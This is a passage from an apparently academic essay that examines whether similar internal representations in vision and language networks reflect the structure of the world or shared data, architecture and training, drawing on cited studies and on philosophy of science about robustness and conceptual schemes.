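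All three factors mattered. Training raised the average correlation across the brain from 0.03 to 0.09, and the correlation reached 0.45 at the best-predicted location. Size had a smaller effect. Among four networks trained on the same 1.7 billion images, the correlation rose from 0.096 for the smallest, with 21 million weights, to 0.107 for the largest, with 1.1 billion.

The comparison of image types used three networks of identical design, each trained on 10 million images. One was trained on everyday photographs, such as Instagram posts and street views, another on satellite images, and the third on microscope images of cells with fluorescent dyes. All three became more brain-like with training. The network trained on everyday photographs became significantly more brain-like than the other two, and the difference appeared in most of the brain regions examined, from the first visual area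 of the cortex to the prefrontal cortex.

So networks can become somewhat more brain-like without training on images of dogs or sofas. Raugel and colleagues suggest that all three kinds of image share simple statistical properties, which are enough for networks to begin to resemble the brain, mainly its early visual areas. Images of almost anything contain edges and textures, and a network must represent these to tell images apart. This is some evidence that a shared world lies behind the agreement, but edges and textures are very different from categories such as "dog" or "planet".

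The advantage of training on everyday photographs has two possible explanations. The satellite and cell networks may have learned a different general way of representing images. Or they may have been at a disadvantage only because the test used everyday photographs, which were familiar to the third network and to the people in the scanner but unlike anything the other two had seen. Tests on satellite images would help to distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the differences they saw between familiar and unfamiliar test items arose because networks are less consistent in representing inputs that are unlike their training data.

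Satellite images also show how an instrument limits what a network can learn. Each pixel covers about 0.6 metres of ground, so a dog takes up one or two pixels and looks much the same as a wolf or a dustbin. A network trained only on such images could not learn separate categories for dogs and wolves, though it might learn distinctions among roofs, crops and roads that few people make.

Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared satellite images of neighbourhoods with descriptions that a language model had written from memory. The median similarity was 0.60. This figure is not comparable with the scores for neighbour overlap, because the method first searches for the directions in which the image and text vectors match best. Adding the text to the images also improved predictions of poverty, raising R² from about 0.63 to about 0.77, so the text contained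 information that the images lacked.

Smell can be studied with data that does not come from cameras or written records. Ramidi and Scharp report that Kumar and colleagues compared the chemical features of thousands of odorous molecules with the words people use for their smells, such as "citrus" and "woody". Molecules with similar chemistry tended to have similar descriptions, and a program given only the chemistry could predict the descriptions with a score of 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The words must therefore correspond to some property of the molecules. But they also depend on human smell receptors, and an animal with different receptors might group the same molecules differently.

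Comparisons with other animals partly test whether the shared structure is specifically human. In a study by Cichy and colleagues, which Ramidi and Scharp also review, people and macaques looked at the same 92 pictures of objects. Human brain activity between about 66 and 141 milliseconds after a picture appeared resembled activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects. Macaques don't take photographs or write captions, so human culture can't be the whole explanation. But they have eyes much like ours and also live among solid objects of roughly human size.

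## How much comes from shared architecture and training method?

Two networks can also have similar representations because engineers built and trained them alike. A network's architecture consists of the kinds of layer it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Its training method is the goal it is trained on, such as predicting the next word, and the procedure that adjusts its weights. A shared architecture or training method could produce similar representations even if the networks' data had nothing in common, so both are alternatives to the explanation in premise 2, that the similarity comes from the structure of the world.

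### Agreement before any learning

A new network has random weights and has learned nothing, but it does not scramble its inputs. Suppose a neuron multiplies each entry of an input x by a random weight and adds up the results. This gives r · x, where r is the list of weights. If the weights are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then for any two inputs x and y

average of (r · x)(r · y) = x · y

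The average is over all possible random weights. A layer with thousands of neurons in effect averages over thousands of random draws, so its similarity scores, divided by the number of neurons, come close to those of the raw inputs. Two wide layers with different random weights will therefore have nearly the same similarity structure. For example, two photographs that differ in a single pixel start out close together in both.

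Architecture can add further agreement. A network that averages the vectors of the words in a sentence gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector, whatever its weights are. Any two networks of this design share this feature before training, so it cannot show that they have learned the same things about the world. An untrained baseline measures such agreement by comparing networks whose weights are still random.

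### Three untrained baselines

Three studies from 2026 report untrained baselines, and they differ enormously.

| Study | What it compared | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| | | Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base on pairs of words | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
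| | | Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Shang and colleagues | 44 vision and language models on captioned photographs | Agreement on directions between items | Near 0 | 0.31–0.73 |

Training seems to make networks less alike as measured by CKA, but much of this may be because wide layers inflate CKA. Cárdenas Piepereit's test used 24 pairs of words, so at most 48 items. If the vectors for 48 items spread evenly over 38 directions, as random vectors with hundreds of entries easily can, chance alone gives a CKA of 38/47, or 0.81. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the trained networks' tiny score to a few neurons with extremely large values, which dominate the comparison. If the vectors vary mostly along one direction, chance gives 1/47, or about 0.02, which is roughly what the trained networks scored. Neither figure is strong evidence of what the two networks share.

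Inflation is a less complete explanation of the 0.864 score. With 800 problems, chance would produce that score only if the vectors spread evenly over about 690 of a possible 799 directions. The same study's neighbour overlap, which width does not inflate, also fell with training. Chance overlap is about 0.01, too low to explain why the untrained models shared most of their near neighbours.

Neighbour overlap between untrained models is 0.592 in one study and about 0.05 in another, probably because the studies used different models and inputs. The 14 language models in the first study share a basic design in which each word can draw only on the words before it. Many of the 800 problems also share words, and even a random network can detect shared words. Cárdenas Piepereit, by contrast, compared a model of that design with one whose words draw on both earlier and later words. The words chosen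 for that study are not spelled alike, so the two random networks had little surface similarity to pick up.

Shang and colleagues' measure is less likely to score highly by chance, because evening out the vectors keeps a few dominant directions from inflating the score, and accidental matches do not carry over to the new items used for scoring. The study also reports a control measure of whether the offset between two models' vectors is the same for different items. Its scores were between 0.87 and 0.96 even for untrained networks, because it picks up any constant difference between the two models' average vectors.

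Usama and Chang conclude that language models start out similar and that learning drives them apart, "the opposite of what the PRH [Platonic representation hypothesis] implies". They are right that nobody should credit a high CKA between two language models to learning without checking the baseline. But lower agreement after training does not mean that the models have learned less about a common world. Two people who cannot read might shelve a library by book size and agree almost perfectly. If they learn to read and start shelving by subject, they will agree less, although both now know more about the books.

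As the analogy also shows, subtracting the untrained score from the trained one does not isolate what was learned, because training can replace the original similarities instead of adding to them. The baseline matters most for networks that take the same kind of input, because they share raw similarities from the start. A picture and its caption share no pixels or words, so the representations of untrained vision and language networks have almost nothing in common. Shared wiring before training is therefore a poor explanation of the agreement between representations of pictures and captions.

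### Design and goal after training

A network's design can influence what it learns, even if the design produces no agreement by itself. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) compared families of models and found that pairs that shared more neighbours before training also shared more afterwards. The correlation was 0.69 across 21 pairs of vision families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of text families. Squaring these figures shows that the starting overlap accounts, statistically, for about half of the variation in overlap after training among the vision pairs and more than four fifths among the text pairs.

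This is a correlation between model families, and families with similar designs often have similar training goals and data too, so it doesn't show how much of the final agreement the design caused. The correlation still makes it hard to treat architecture as irrelevant once training begins.

Cárdenas Piepereit tried to compare the effects of architecture and training data source directly. At the middle layers, the three models that read only earlier words had a CKA of 0.16 to 0.42 with one another. Their CKA with FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions, was 0.11 or less. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, on this measure, architecture predicts agreement better than the training organisation or data source does. Neighbour overlap does not support that conclusion, because its ranges for the same two comparisons, 0.19–0.43 and 0.10–0.40, largely coincide.

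Cárdenas Piepereit calls the evidence from neighbour overlap inconclusive and warns that architecture tends to go together with particular data and training goals. The comparison suggests that a difference in architecture lowers CKA, though FLAN-T5 also had a different training goal, which may explain some of the gap. Alibaba, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Google each made one of the four models, so the comparison cannot show that a difference in organisation matters less than a difference in architecture.

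The evidence about training goals is stronger. Gröger and colleagues grouped vision models by training method and measured each group's average neighbour overlap with a set of language models, using 1,024 of the Wikipedia pairs.

| How the vision models learned | Average overlap with language models |
|---|---|
| Matching images with captions (CLIP) | 0.140 |
| Matching images with captions (SigLIP) | 0.134 |
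| CLIP, with further training to classify images | 0.112 |
| Imitating a slowly changing copy of itself (self-distillation) | 0.109 |
| Classifying labelled images | 0.100 |
| Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.058 |

Among networks that learned from images alone, those trained by self-distillation shared nearly twice as many neighbours with language models as those trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Both kinds saw plenty of photographs of the same world, but self-distillation rewards getting the overall content right, while filling in hidden parts rewards getting the pixels right. Shang and colleagues found a similar gap with their measure of directions.

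Gröger and colleagues also prove that a difference between two training goals can limit how far networks agree. Suppose each goal, if a network achieved it perfectly, would make certain items the neighbours of a given photograph, and let γ be the share of these neighbours on which the two goals differ. Leaving aside a small smoothing term, the neighbour overlap between two perfectly trained networks for that photograph cannot exceed 1 − γ. If the goals differ on half of the neighbours, the limit is 0.5, however much data or computing power is added.

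Nobody can observe γ directly for real models, so the overlaps in the table estimate the ceiling but don't test the theorem. The theorem still matters for premise 2, because it shows that scale alone need not make networks converge if their training goals differ. A defender could reply that the most capable networks are trained for many goals at once, which is the multitask scaling hypothesis again. That reply works only if the combined goals pick out the same neighbours.

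### The order of training

Two networks with the same design, goal and starting weights can also differ because of what they learned first. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, in identical batches, for 10,000 weight updates.

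Mutlu counted a pair as matched if both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard. Their average CKA over two layers was about 0.86, which Mutlu reports as a "history score" of 0.139 (1 minus the CKA). The matched networks gave different answers to 3.06% of the test images.

Across all 20 pairs after 10,000 updates, the two groups of networks had error rates of about 1.4% and 1.5%, so two such networks could disagree on at most 2.9% of images. They actually disagreed on 2.74%, which means that networks with nearly the same score made their mistakes on almost entirely different images.

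The difference also lasted. In a further test with five pairs, the history score was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000. The increase could be chance, but the score showed no sign of falling to zero. Mutlu also found that the effect did not depend on teaching the networks different digits at different times. When one stage used upright digits and the other used the same digits turned by 90 degrees, the matched networks still had a score of 0.162.

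The networks contained much the same information, arranged differently. Mutlu froze them and trained new classifiers on their vectors. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the two networks' classifiers performed within half a percentage point of each other. With 50, they differed by about 0.6 points. The score after 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115 when a standard type of neuron, which stops adjusting when its input is negative, was replaced with one that keeps adjusting slightly. However, five pairs are too few to settle the cause.

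The networks are tiny and the task is easy. The experiment also compares only opposite task orders, so it does not show how much two networks would differ if they had the same order but different random batches. And all the networks had to sort images into the same ten digits, so they could disagree about which digit an image showed but not about the categories themselves. The experiment is still good evidence against the simple view that enough common training erases the effects of a network's earlier training.

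### Which kinds of agreement recur?

Shi and colleagues prove two theorems about when separate training runs can be expected to agree. One is about the training procedure for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one table of numbers and rebuilds it with another.

For a single feature of the input, the encoder multiplies the feature by e and the decoder multiplies the result by w, so the network rebuilds the feature perfectly if e × w = 1. Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. If training proceeds in tiny steps with no penalty on large weights, e² − w² never changes. A network that starts with e² − w² = 1.5 therefore ends with e² = 2 and w² = 0.5, while one that starts at −1.5 ends with e² = 0.5 and w² = 2.

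Suppose there are two features. Run A starts at 1.5 for feature one and −1.5 for feature two, and run B starts with these values swapped. Both learn to rebuild every input perfectly. Consider three items with feature values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In run A, the squared distance from the first item is 2 to the second and 0.5 to the third. In run B, it is 0.5 to the second and 2 to the third. The first item's nearest neighbour is therefore the third item in run A and the second in run B. More data would not change this, because the random starting weights determine how much each run stretches each feature.

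By the general theorem, two such runs almost surely have a CKA below 1, however much data they get. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removes the problem, because e² + w² is smallest when e and w are equal. Forcing the decoder to mirror the encoder also removes it. Ziyin and Chuang's networks stopped matching under weight decay because they received the data in different forms. Both runs here receive the data in the same form, so the two results are consistent.

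Shi and colleagues' simulations of the linear autoencoder mostly supported this. Without weight decay or another remedy, none of the 48 pairs of runs met their standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any sample size up to 65,536. With weight decay, mirrored weights or very small starting weights, the runs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more examples.

The other theorem concerns two idealised contrastive learners that receive the same kind of data but have different goals, because each minimises a different measure of error. As their samples grow, the order of distances between items becomes the same in both, so their neighbours and spanning trees match. But a squared distance D in one becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where e is now the base of natural logarithms and t is a setting of the first learner. With t = 1, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become about 0.79, 1.26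 and 1.73. The CKA of the two learners stays below 1 even with unlimited data.

Two learners can need a lot of data before they rank distances in the same order. In a simulation with only eight test items, none of the 96 pairs of learners ranked all the distances identically with 268 million examples, while 94 did with 17 billion.

Results from less idealised networks were mixed. Shi and colleagues trained image networks on 25,000 and 250,000 pictures and compared the layer just before the output. Weight decay again produced agreement, and in one experiment all 96 pairs of networks agreed on neighbours and distances at both dataset sizes. But at 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs also agreed on neighbours without weight decay, which contradicted the researchers' prediction. Small starting weights should have worked about as well as weight decay, but they did not when the researchers used momentum,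 a common technique that carries part of each adjustment over to the next.

Broad agreement on neighbours may therefore be more robust in real networks than the autoencoder result suggests. The theorem about goals also cannot explain the main gap between vision and language models, because those models do not rank distances in the same order. The theorems do show that agreement between runs can depend on an engineer's settings even when the data, and whatever produces them, stay the same.

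### Similar systems for similar hardware

Engineers do not choose these settings independently of one another. All 44 vision and language models that Shang and colleagues compared are transformers, a design that repeatedly lets each part of an input draw information from the other parts. The vision and language models in the 2024 comparison of pictures with captions were also transformers. Studies of "different architectures" therefore often compare variations on the same design.

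AI laboratories use similar architectures partly because of hardware. They train large models on graphics processors, which are fast because they do huge numbers of similar multiplications at once. A transformer can process all the words of a training text in parallel, whereas older recurrent networks had to process them one at a time. A design that left most of a processor's capacity unused would be expensive to scale up, even if it could learn just as well. Laboratories also copy one another's successful methods, including weight decay and next-word prediction, because this is cheaper and safer than developing new ones.

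A defender of premise 2 could say that transformers spread because they are good at capturing the structure of the world. This is probably partly true, because a design that learned nothing useful would not have spread on any hardware. But transformers were good by the standard of tests that people wrote, at a price laboratories could pay, on chips manufacturers already sold. Huh and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers may be steering AI towards human-like representations. Popular designs could share a blind spot that comparisons among them would not reveal.

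## How much does agreement prove when models are not independent?

If three people watched a car accident from different windows and all remember a red car, the car was probably red. If two of them only heard about it from the third, their agreement adds no evidence. Neural networks are not fully independent either, because they share training data, designs and training methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

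Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, points out that if each of m independent ways of reaching a result fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ. For example, three independent witnesses who are each wrong 20% of the time will all be wrong only 0.8% of the time, but if all three rely on the same report, they will all be wrong 20% of the time.

### Common causes

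In work published in 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events occur together more often than chance predicts and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but usually at almost the same time, which suggests a common source underground.

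Suppose, with invented numbers, that underground pressure surges in 10% of hours. Two geysers each erupt in 90% of the hours with a surge and 10% of the others, and nothing else connects them. Each then erupts in 18% of all hours. If they were unrelated, they would erupt together in about 3% of hours, but they do so in 9%. During a surge, they erupt together 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), as expected if they erupt independently. Once someone knows whether there is a surge, one geyser's eruption gives no further information about the other.

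If two networks represent items alike and neither learned from the other, the principle implies that something caused both to do so. But the world, the people who made the data and the engineers who chose the designs all influenced both networks, and the principle does not identify which of them is responsible. It also has exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, a factor can pass the statistical test without being a common cause, as the surge does. Adjusting the statistics for shared data would therefore not establish what caused the agreement. Researchers have to change a suspected cause and see whether the agreement changes too.

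### Robustness in biology

Biologists face a similar problem with mathematical models, all of which simplify. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying a problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If these "independent lies", as he called them, all give the same result, it is "robust", meaning that it probably does not depend on the simplifications.

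Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models proves little. If at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if every model is false, their shared implication may be false too, and if nobody knows whether any of them is true, the implication remains unproven. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that Levins's method guarantees some dependence between models, because the models share an assumption.

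Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that most models are partly true and partly false, and that his method helps find which part produces a result. Suppose the models share a core C and differ in the parts V₁, V₂ and so on. If C combined with each V gives the result, and the Vs cover all the admissible alternatives, the result follows from C alone.

This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't help premise 2 much. When many networks agree, their agreement probably depends on what they share rather than on the features that differ between them. They share human-made data and usually the transformer design, as well as the world.

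Wimsatt describes a case in which shared assumptions misled a field. Biologists disputed whether natural selection between groups, rather than individuals, has much effect on evolution. Twelve mathematical models allowed for group selection, but almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles in which group selection overpowered individual selection under a wide range of conditions. He went back to the models and found five common, unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so a wish to reach one conclusion can't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames simplifying habits they all shared. Networks from rival laboratories could also agree for a reason no one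 has noticed.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, contrasts models of this kind with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, we can reasonably believe them, because different faults would be unlikely to produce the same number. The person's weight causes the readings, whereas real predators and prey do not cause a mathematical model's conclusions about them.

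Trained networks are more like scales in this respect, since the dog in a photograph helps cause the data a network learns from. That favours premise 2. But Harris also cites a warning from Bovens and Hartmann that instruments will agree if they accurately measure the wrong thing. Ten good scales will all overstate someone's body weight by the same amount if the person steps on each in the same heavy boots. Networks might likewise agree because they accurately record what people photograph and write about.

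### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the structure of the world causes the agreement between networks, so that the agreement would appear even without shared human data and similar designs. Let H2 be the hypothesis that shared human data and similar designs cause the agreement.

Suppose the agreement observed so far had a probability of 0.9 if H1 is true and 0.7 if H2 is true. The second figure is high because people made both the pictures and the captions, so we would expect agreement even if H2 is true. The agreement is then 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, times as likely under H1. If we start with even odds, multiplying by this ratio gives odds of 1.29 to 1 for H1, which is a probability of 1.29/2.29, or 56%.

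Ten such results would multiply the odds by about 12 and raise the probability of H1 to 93%, but only if they were independent under each hypothesis. Independence here means that, for someone who already knew which hypothesis was true, one agreement would not make the next more likely. If a single common cause produces all ten, the first result guarantees the other nine, and all ten together multiply the odds by only about 1.29.

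The existing results overlap a good deal. For example, the 204 pairs in the study by Gröger and colleagues come from only 29 networks, and all the comparisons use the same Wikipedia pictures and captions.

Now suppose that researchers compare networks that have different designs and learned from data people did not select. Suppose also that the probability of agreement is 0.8 under H1 and 0.1 under H2. Agreement would then be eight times as likely under H1, and observing it would raise the probability of H1 from 50% to 89%. If the networks failed to agree, the probability of H1 would instead fall to 18%. One such result would be stronger evidence than several results that both hypotheses predict.

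### What partial independence is worth

A defender of premise 2 can reply that the existing results are not mere copies of one another. For instance, vision and language models share almost no training items, and their untrained versions hardly agree. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris about mathematical models, similarly argues that agreement can raise confidence somewhat even without full independence, which it accepts is not credible. On this view, high confidence still requires showing that every false assumption is independent.

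The worked example can give a rough estimate of this. Suppose that each result after the first has some chance of repeating it because the same cause produced both. Otherwise it is an independent test, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 as before. Ten agreements then change even odds as follows.

| Chance that a later result merely repeats the first | Combined ratio in favour of H1 | Probability of H1 |
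|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.29 | 56% |
| 80% | 1.87 | 65% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0% | 12.3 | 93% |

So agreement between partly independent models does count as evidence, but each agreement adds little when the overlap is large. At 80% overlap, it would take 45 agreements to match the one test with a ratio of 8. If each result were as likely under H2 as under H1, no number of results would favor H1.

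The actual evidence is hard to place in this table, but it is probably closer to 80% than to 0%, because most comparisons between vision and language models rely on human-made data and transformers, and several use the same test items. Using different data files does not move it far towards 0%. Menon argues in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can depend on different materials, assumptions or theories and still not be independent enough to justify an argument from their agreement.

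### An experiment that would count

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. One explanation was that a vital force in living matter caused the motion. Brown found the same motion with pollen from other plants, but testing a hundred more species would not have ruled out a vital force, because all pollen comes from living things. He then tried powdered minerals, and they moved too.

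Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, uses this history to argue that a new experiment should be judged by whether it can discriminate between explanations, not by whether it is independent of earlier ones. Brown's experiments shared the water and the way the particles were suspended, among other things, so many of them could have misled him for the same reason. His test with stone was still useful because it could distinguish a vital force from other explanations. For H2, the equivalent test is to compare two networks that share neither human-selected data nor a design.

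A suitable experiment would vary four things, with at least two options for each:

- Data source: recordings that people chose to make, or automatic recordings on a fixed schedule.
- Architecture: a transformer, or a convolutional network, which scans its input with small filters.
- Objective: matching related items, or filling in hidden parts of an item.
- Sensor: an ordinary camera, or radar.

One network for each combination of these options makes 16 networks and 120 pairs. The 32 pairs whose networks differ in only one respect would show how much agreement each factor accounts for. The eight pairs whose networks differ in all four matter most, because a defender of H2 could attribute agreement in any other pair to a factor the two networks share.

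All the networks need matching test items, such as the same plots of land recorded by camera and by radar. Researchers should draw the plots at random from a map, because choosing interesting places would reintroduce human selection. They also need untrained networks to give a baseline score, which could be high here because a coastline has the same outline in both kinds of image. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights would show how high the score can go. If even those disagreed, the test would provide no evidence about H1.

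The scores need the shuffling correction described earlier, including the allowance for choosing the best pair of layers. The researchers should also report both neighbour overlap and a measure of the whole similarity table, because the two measures have led to different conclusions about convergence.

Before training the networks, they should write down what each hypothesis predicts. H1 predicts that the eight most dissimilar pairs will agree well above the untrained baseline, and that their agreement will rise as the networks grow. H2 predicts that agreement in those pairs will drop close to the baseline, however large the networks are. The example used 0.8 and 0.1 rather than 1 and 0 because neither prediction is certain. Even if H1 is true, the networks might fail to agree because radar and cameras record different information, and even if H2 is true, they might agree about simple features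 such as edges.

Agreement is much weaker evidence when researchers choose the measure after seeing the results. Suppose they tried five measures and counted the test as passed if any of them showed agreement. If each measure independently had a 0.1 chance of showing agreement under H2, there would be a 0.41 chance that at least one did. The ratio in favour of H1 would fall from 8 to about 2.4, which would raise the probability of H1 from 50% to only 71%. This concern arises in practice, since Huh and colleagues settled on neighbour overlap after CKA had shown a very weak trend.

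Existing studies cover parts of the design.

| Part of the design | Studies that cover some of it | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Li and colleagues varied the overlap in training items. Raugel and colleagues trained networks on satellite and microscope images. | Li and colleagues' networks learned from the same collections. Raugel and colleagues compared networks with brains, not with one another. |
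| Architecture | Huh and colleagues included both ResNets and transformers among their 78 vision models. | The ResNets all learned by contrastive methods, so architecture and objective partly changed together. |
| Objective | Shang and colleagues compared vision models trained in six ways, including classification, matching captions and filling in hidden parts. | All the models were transformers, and people took the photographs. |
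| Sensor | Koepke and colleagues compared language models with video and audio networks. | People chose what to record and wrote the captions. |
| Untrained baseline | Shang and colleagues, Usama and Chang, and Cárdenas Piepereit all measured one. | The results differ enormously between measures and models. |
| Corrected scores | Gröger and colleagues applied the shuffling correction. | They tested only older language models, on Wikipedia items. |

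An easy first test would be to compare two of Raugel and colleagues' networks, one trained on satellite images and the other on microscope images, using test pictures unfamiliar to both. Any agreement could still come from their shared architecture and objective, but not from training on everyday photographs, since neither network was trained on them.

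## Does sharing a similarity structure mean sharing a conceptual scheme?

Even if the satellite and microscope networks agreed, and later experiments removed every doubt about shared data and design, the argument from convergence would still need premise 3, that sharing a similarity structure is the same as sharing a conceptual scheme, or at least enough for it. The premise is most plausible if two networks agree perfectly, with a neighbour overlap and a CKA of 1. Real vision and language models agree much less and share mostly broad groupings.

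Two networks whose similarity structures matched perfectly would have the same relative distances between items, but they could still draw the boundaries between categories in different places. Both could place a mother's brother very close to a father's brother, and a grandfather further away. One might still have a single category for both kinds of uncle, as English does, while the other has two, as Latin does. The networks could also differ in which similarities they rely on when they draw a conclusion, and in what their categories refer to.

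### One structure, two lists of planets

Ptolemy counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. A single similarity structure can carry both lists. Give five of the bodies vectors with four entries each:

| Body | Vector | Planet for Ptolemy? | Planet for Copernicus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Yes | No |
| Moon | (0, 1, 0, 0) | Yes | No |
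| Mars | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Venus | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Earth | (0, 0, 0, 0) | No | Yes |

A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. With weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and a threshold of 0.5, it picks out the Sun, the Moon, Mars and Venus, which Ptolemy counted as planets. With weights of −1, −1, 0, 0 and a threshold of −0.5, it picks out the Earth, Mars and Venus, which Copernicus counted as planets. Two networks could have exactly these vectors, and so score perfectly on every measure of alignment, while one classified the Earth as a planet and the other did not.

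Almost any other numbers would work as well as these tidy ones. A straight line can separate any one of three points on a sheet of paper from the other two, unless all three lie on one line. Four points are too many, because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Each extra dimension allows for one more point, so in four dimensions a linear classifier can divide five points in all 32 possible ways, unless they lie in one flat three-dimensional slice. The vectors in real networks have hundreds or thousands of entries, so the vectors for five bodies would almost never lie in such a slice.

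The table simplifies the history. Kuhn thought Copernicus had added a new category, "satellite", for the Moon. But according to *Moons Are Planets* (2021), scientists of the Copernican Revolution also classed satellites as planets, because they share geological characteristics with the other planets. On this account, the list that leaves out the Moon because it orbits the Earth was a later, popular one. If so, the Moon belongs on the other side of the cut, and weights of −1, 0, 0, 0 with a threshold of −0.5 produce the corrected list from the same five vectors.

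One could reply that the similarity structure itself is the scheme, and that the classifiers are just two entries in a common vocabulary. A modern astronomer can use "Ptolemaic planet" and "Copernican planet" in one sentence without confusion. But this reply changes the definition of a scheme, which was a system of categories by which a thinker sorts the world. A network that has only one of the two classifiers sorts the world in only one way, though its vectors would allow it to learn the other, just as an English speaker can learn *avunculus*. The next section discusses Davidson's question of whether being able to learn or translate another scheme means that there was never a second scheme.

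### Are some cuts more natural than others?

Nobody would want to make most of the 32 cuts. A good similarity structure has wide gaps between some groups of items and almost none between others, so a learner can pick up some categories from a few examples and others only with great difficulty. Two networks with the same structure have the same gaps, so the same categories should be easy for both to learn, and perhaps both will end up with them.

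Suppose a network represents the five bodies by only two properties. The first entry is 3 if a body wanders against the fixed stars, as seen from the Earth, and 0 if not. The second is 1 if a body circles the Sun and 0 if not. The Sun and the Moon are at (3, 0), Mars and Venus at (3, 1), and the Earth at (0, 1). The gap between Ptolemy's planets and the Earth is 3 units, but the gap between Copernicus's planets and the other two bodies is only 1. Ptolemy's planets would still be separable from the Earth if the vectors had errors of nearly 1.5 units, while errors of a little over 0.5 could make Copernicus's planets inseparable from the other bodies. Ptolemy's category would be easier to learn for every network with this structure, and none could separate the Sun from the Moon.

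This reply works well against artificial categories. An emerald first observed in 2051 is not grue, although it looks like every grue emerald seen before. If a network's vectors do not record when people first observe things, the new emerald will lie among the old ones, with no gap separating the grue emeralds from the one that is not grue.

Having few dimensions also limits the possible cuts when there are many items. There are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to divide 1,024 items into two groups. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of the agreement between language and vision. In 100 dimensions, a linear classifier can make only about 10¹⁴¹ of those divisions. A shared structure therefore excludes nearly all conceivable ways of sorting the items, but an enormous number remain.

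The reply is much weaker against the kind of rivalry that interested Kuhn. Wandering against the stars and circling the Sun are both real properties, and both leave a gap in the structure. Which gap is wider depends on the entries of 3 and 1, and swapping them would favour Copernicus. The widest gap is also not always the most useful. We need Ptolemy's category to know which lights will move against the stars, and Copernicus's to explain why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. Discussing Kuhn's later work, McDowell (2025) argues that understanding the vocabulary of an earlier science requires recognising the problems its taxonomy was developed to solve. A table of distances does not record those problems.

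Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy are rival taxonomies with a good deal of structure in common, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* notes, citing work by Simon Saunders. They share mathematical structure rather than a table of similarities, but two systems could likewise share a similarity structure and still have different conceptual schemes.

In practice, learning different categories usually changes a network's structure. When Li and colleagues trained networks on the same images with different labels, the networks that shared fewer labels had lower CKA. Similar structures are therefore some evidence of similar categories, though not a guarantee. But an average over many items could easily miss a difference that matters. Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, writes that the historian must learn a lexicon that differs systematically from today's only "here and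 there". Suppose two networks have the same neighbours for 1,021 of 1,024 items but share none for the Sun, the Moon and the Earth. Their neighbour overlap would still be 0.997, so a change like the Copernican revolution would barely affect the score.

### Which similarities does a network use?

A table of similarities records every similarity between items, including those that don't affect what a network does. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons probably differ slightly in colour, and someone patient enough could pair neurons with objects so that the colour differences matched some relation among the objects. The colours would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

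Some relations between vectors do affect how language models behave. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo and colleagues on questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the model added a vector that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing "China", its answer became "Beijing", and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is only part of the mechanism. Williams also points out that a model that uses one relation need not use others. The experiment shows that moving a vector in a particular direction affects the answer, but alignment scores mostly measure distance, and the experiment doesn't show that overall distance matters to the model's behavior.

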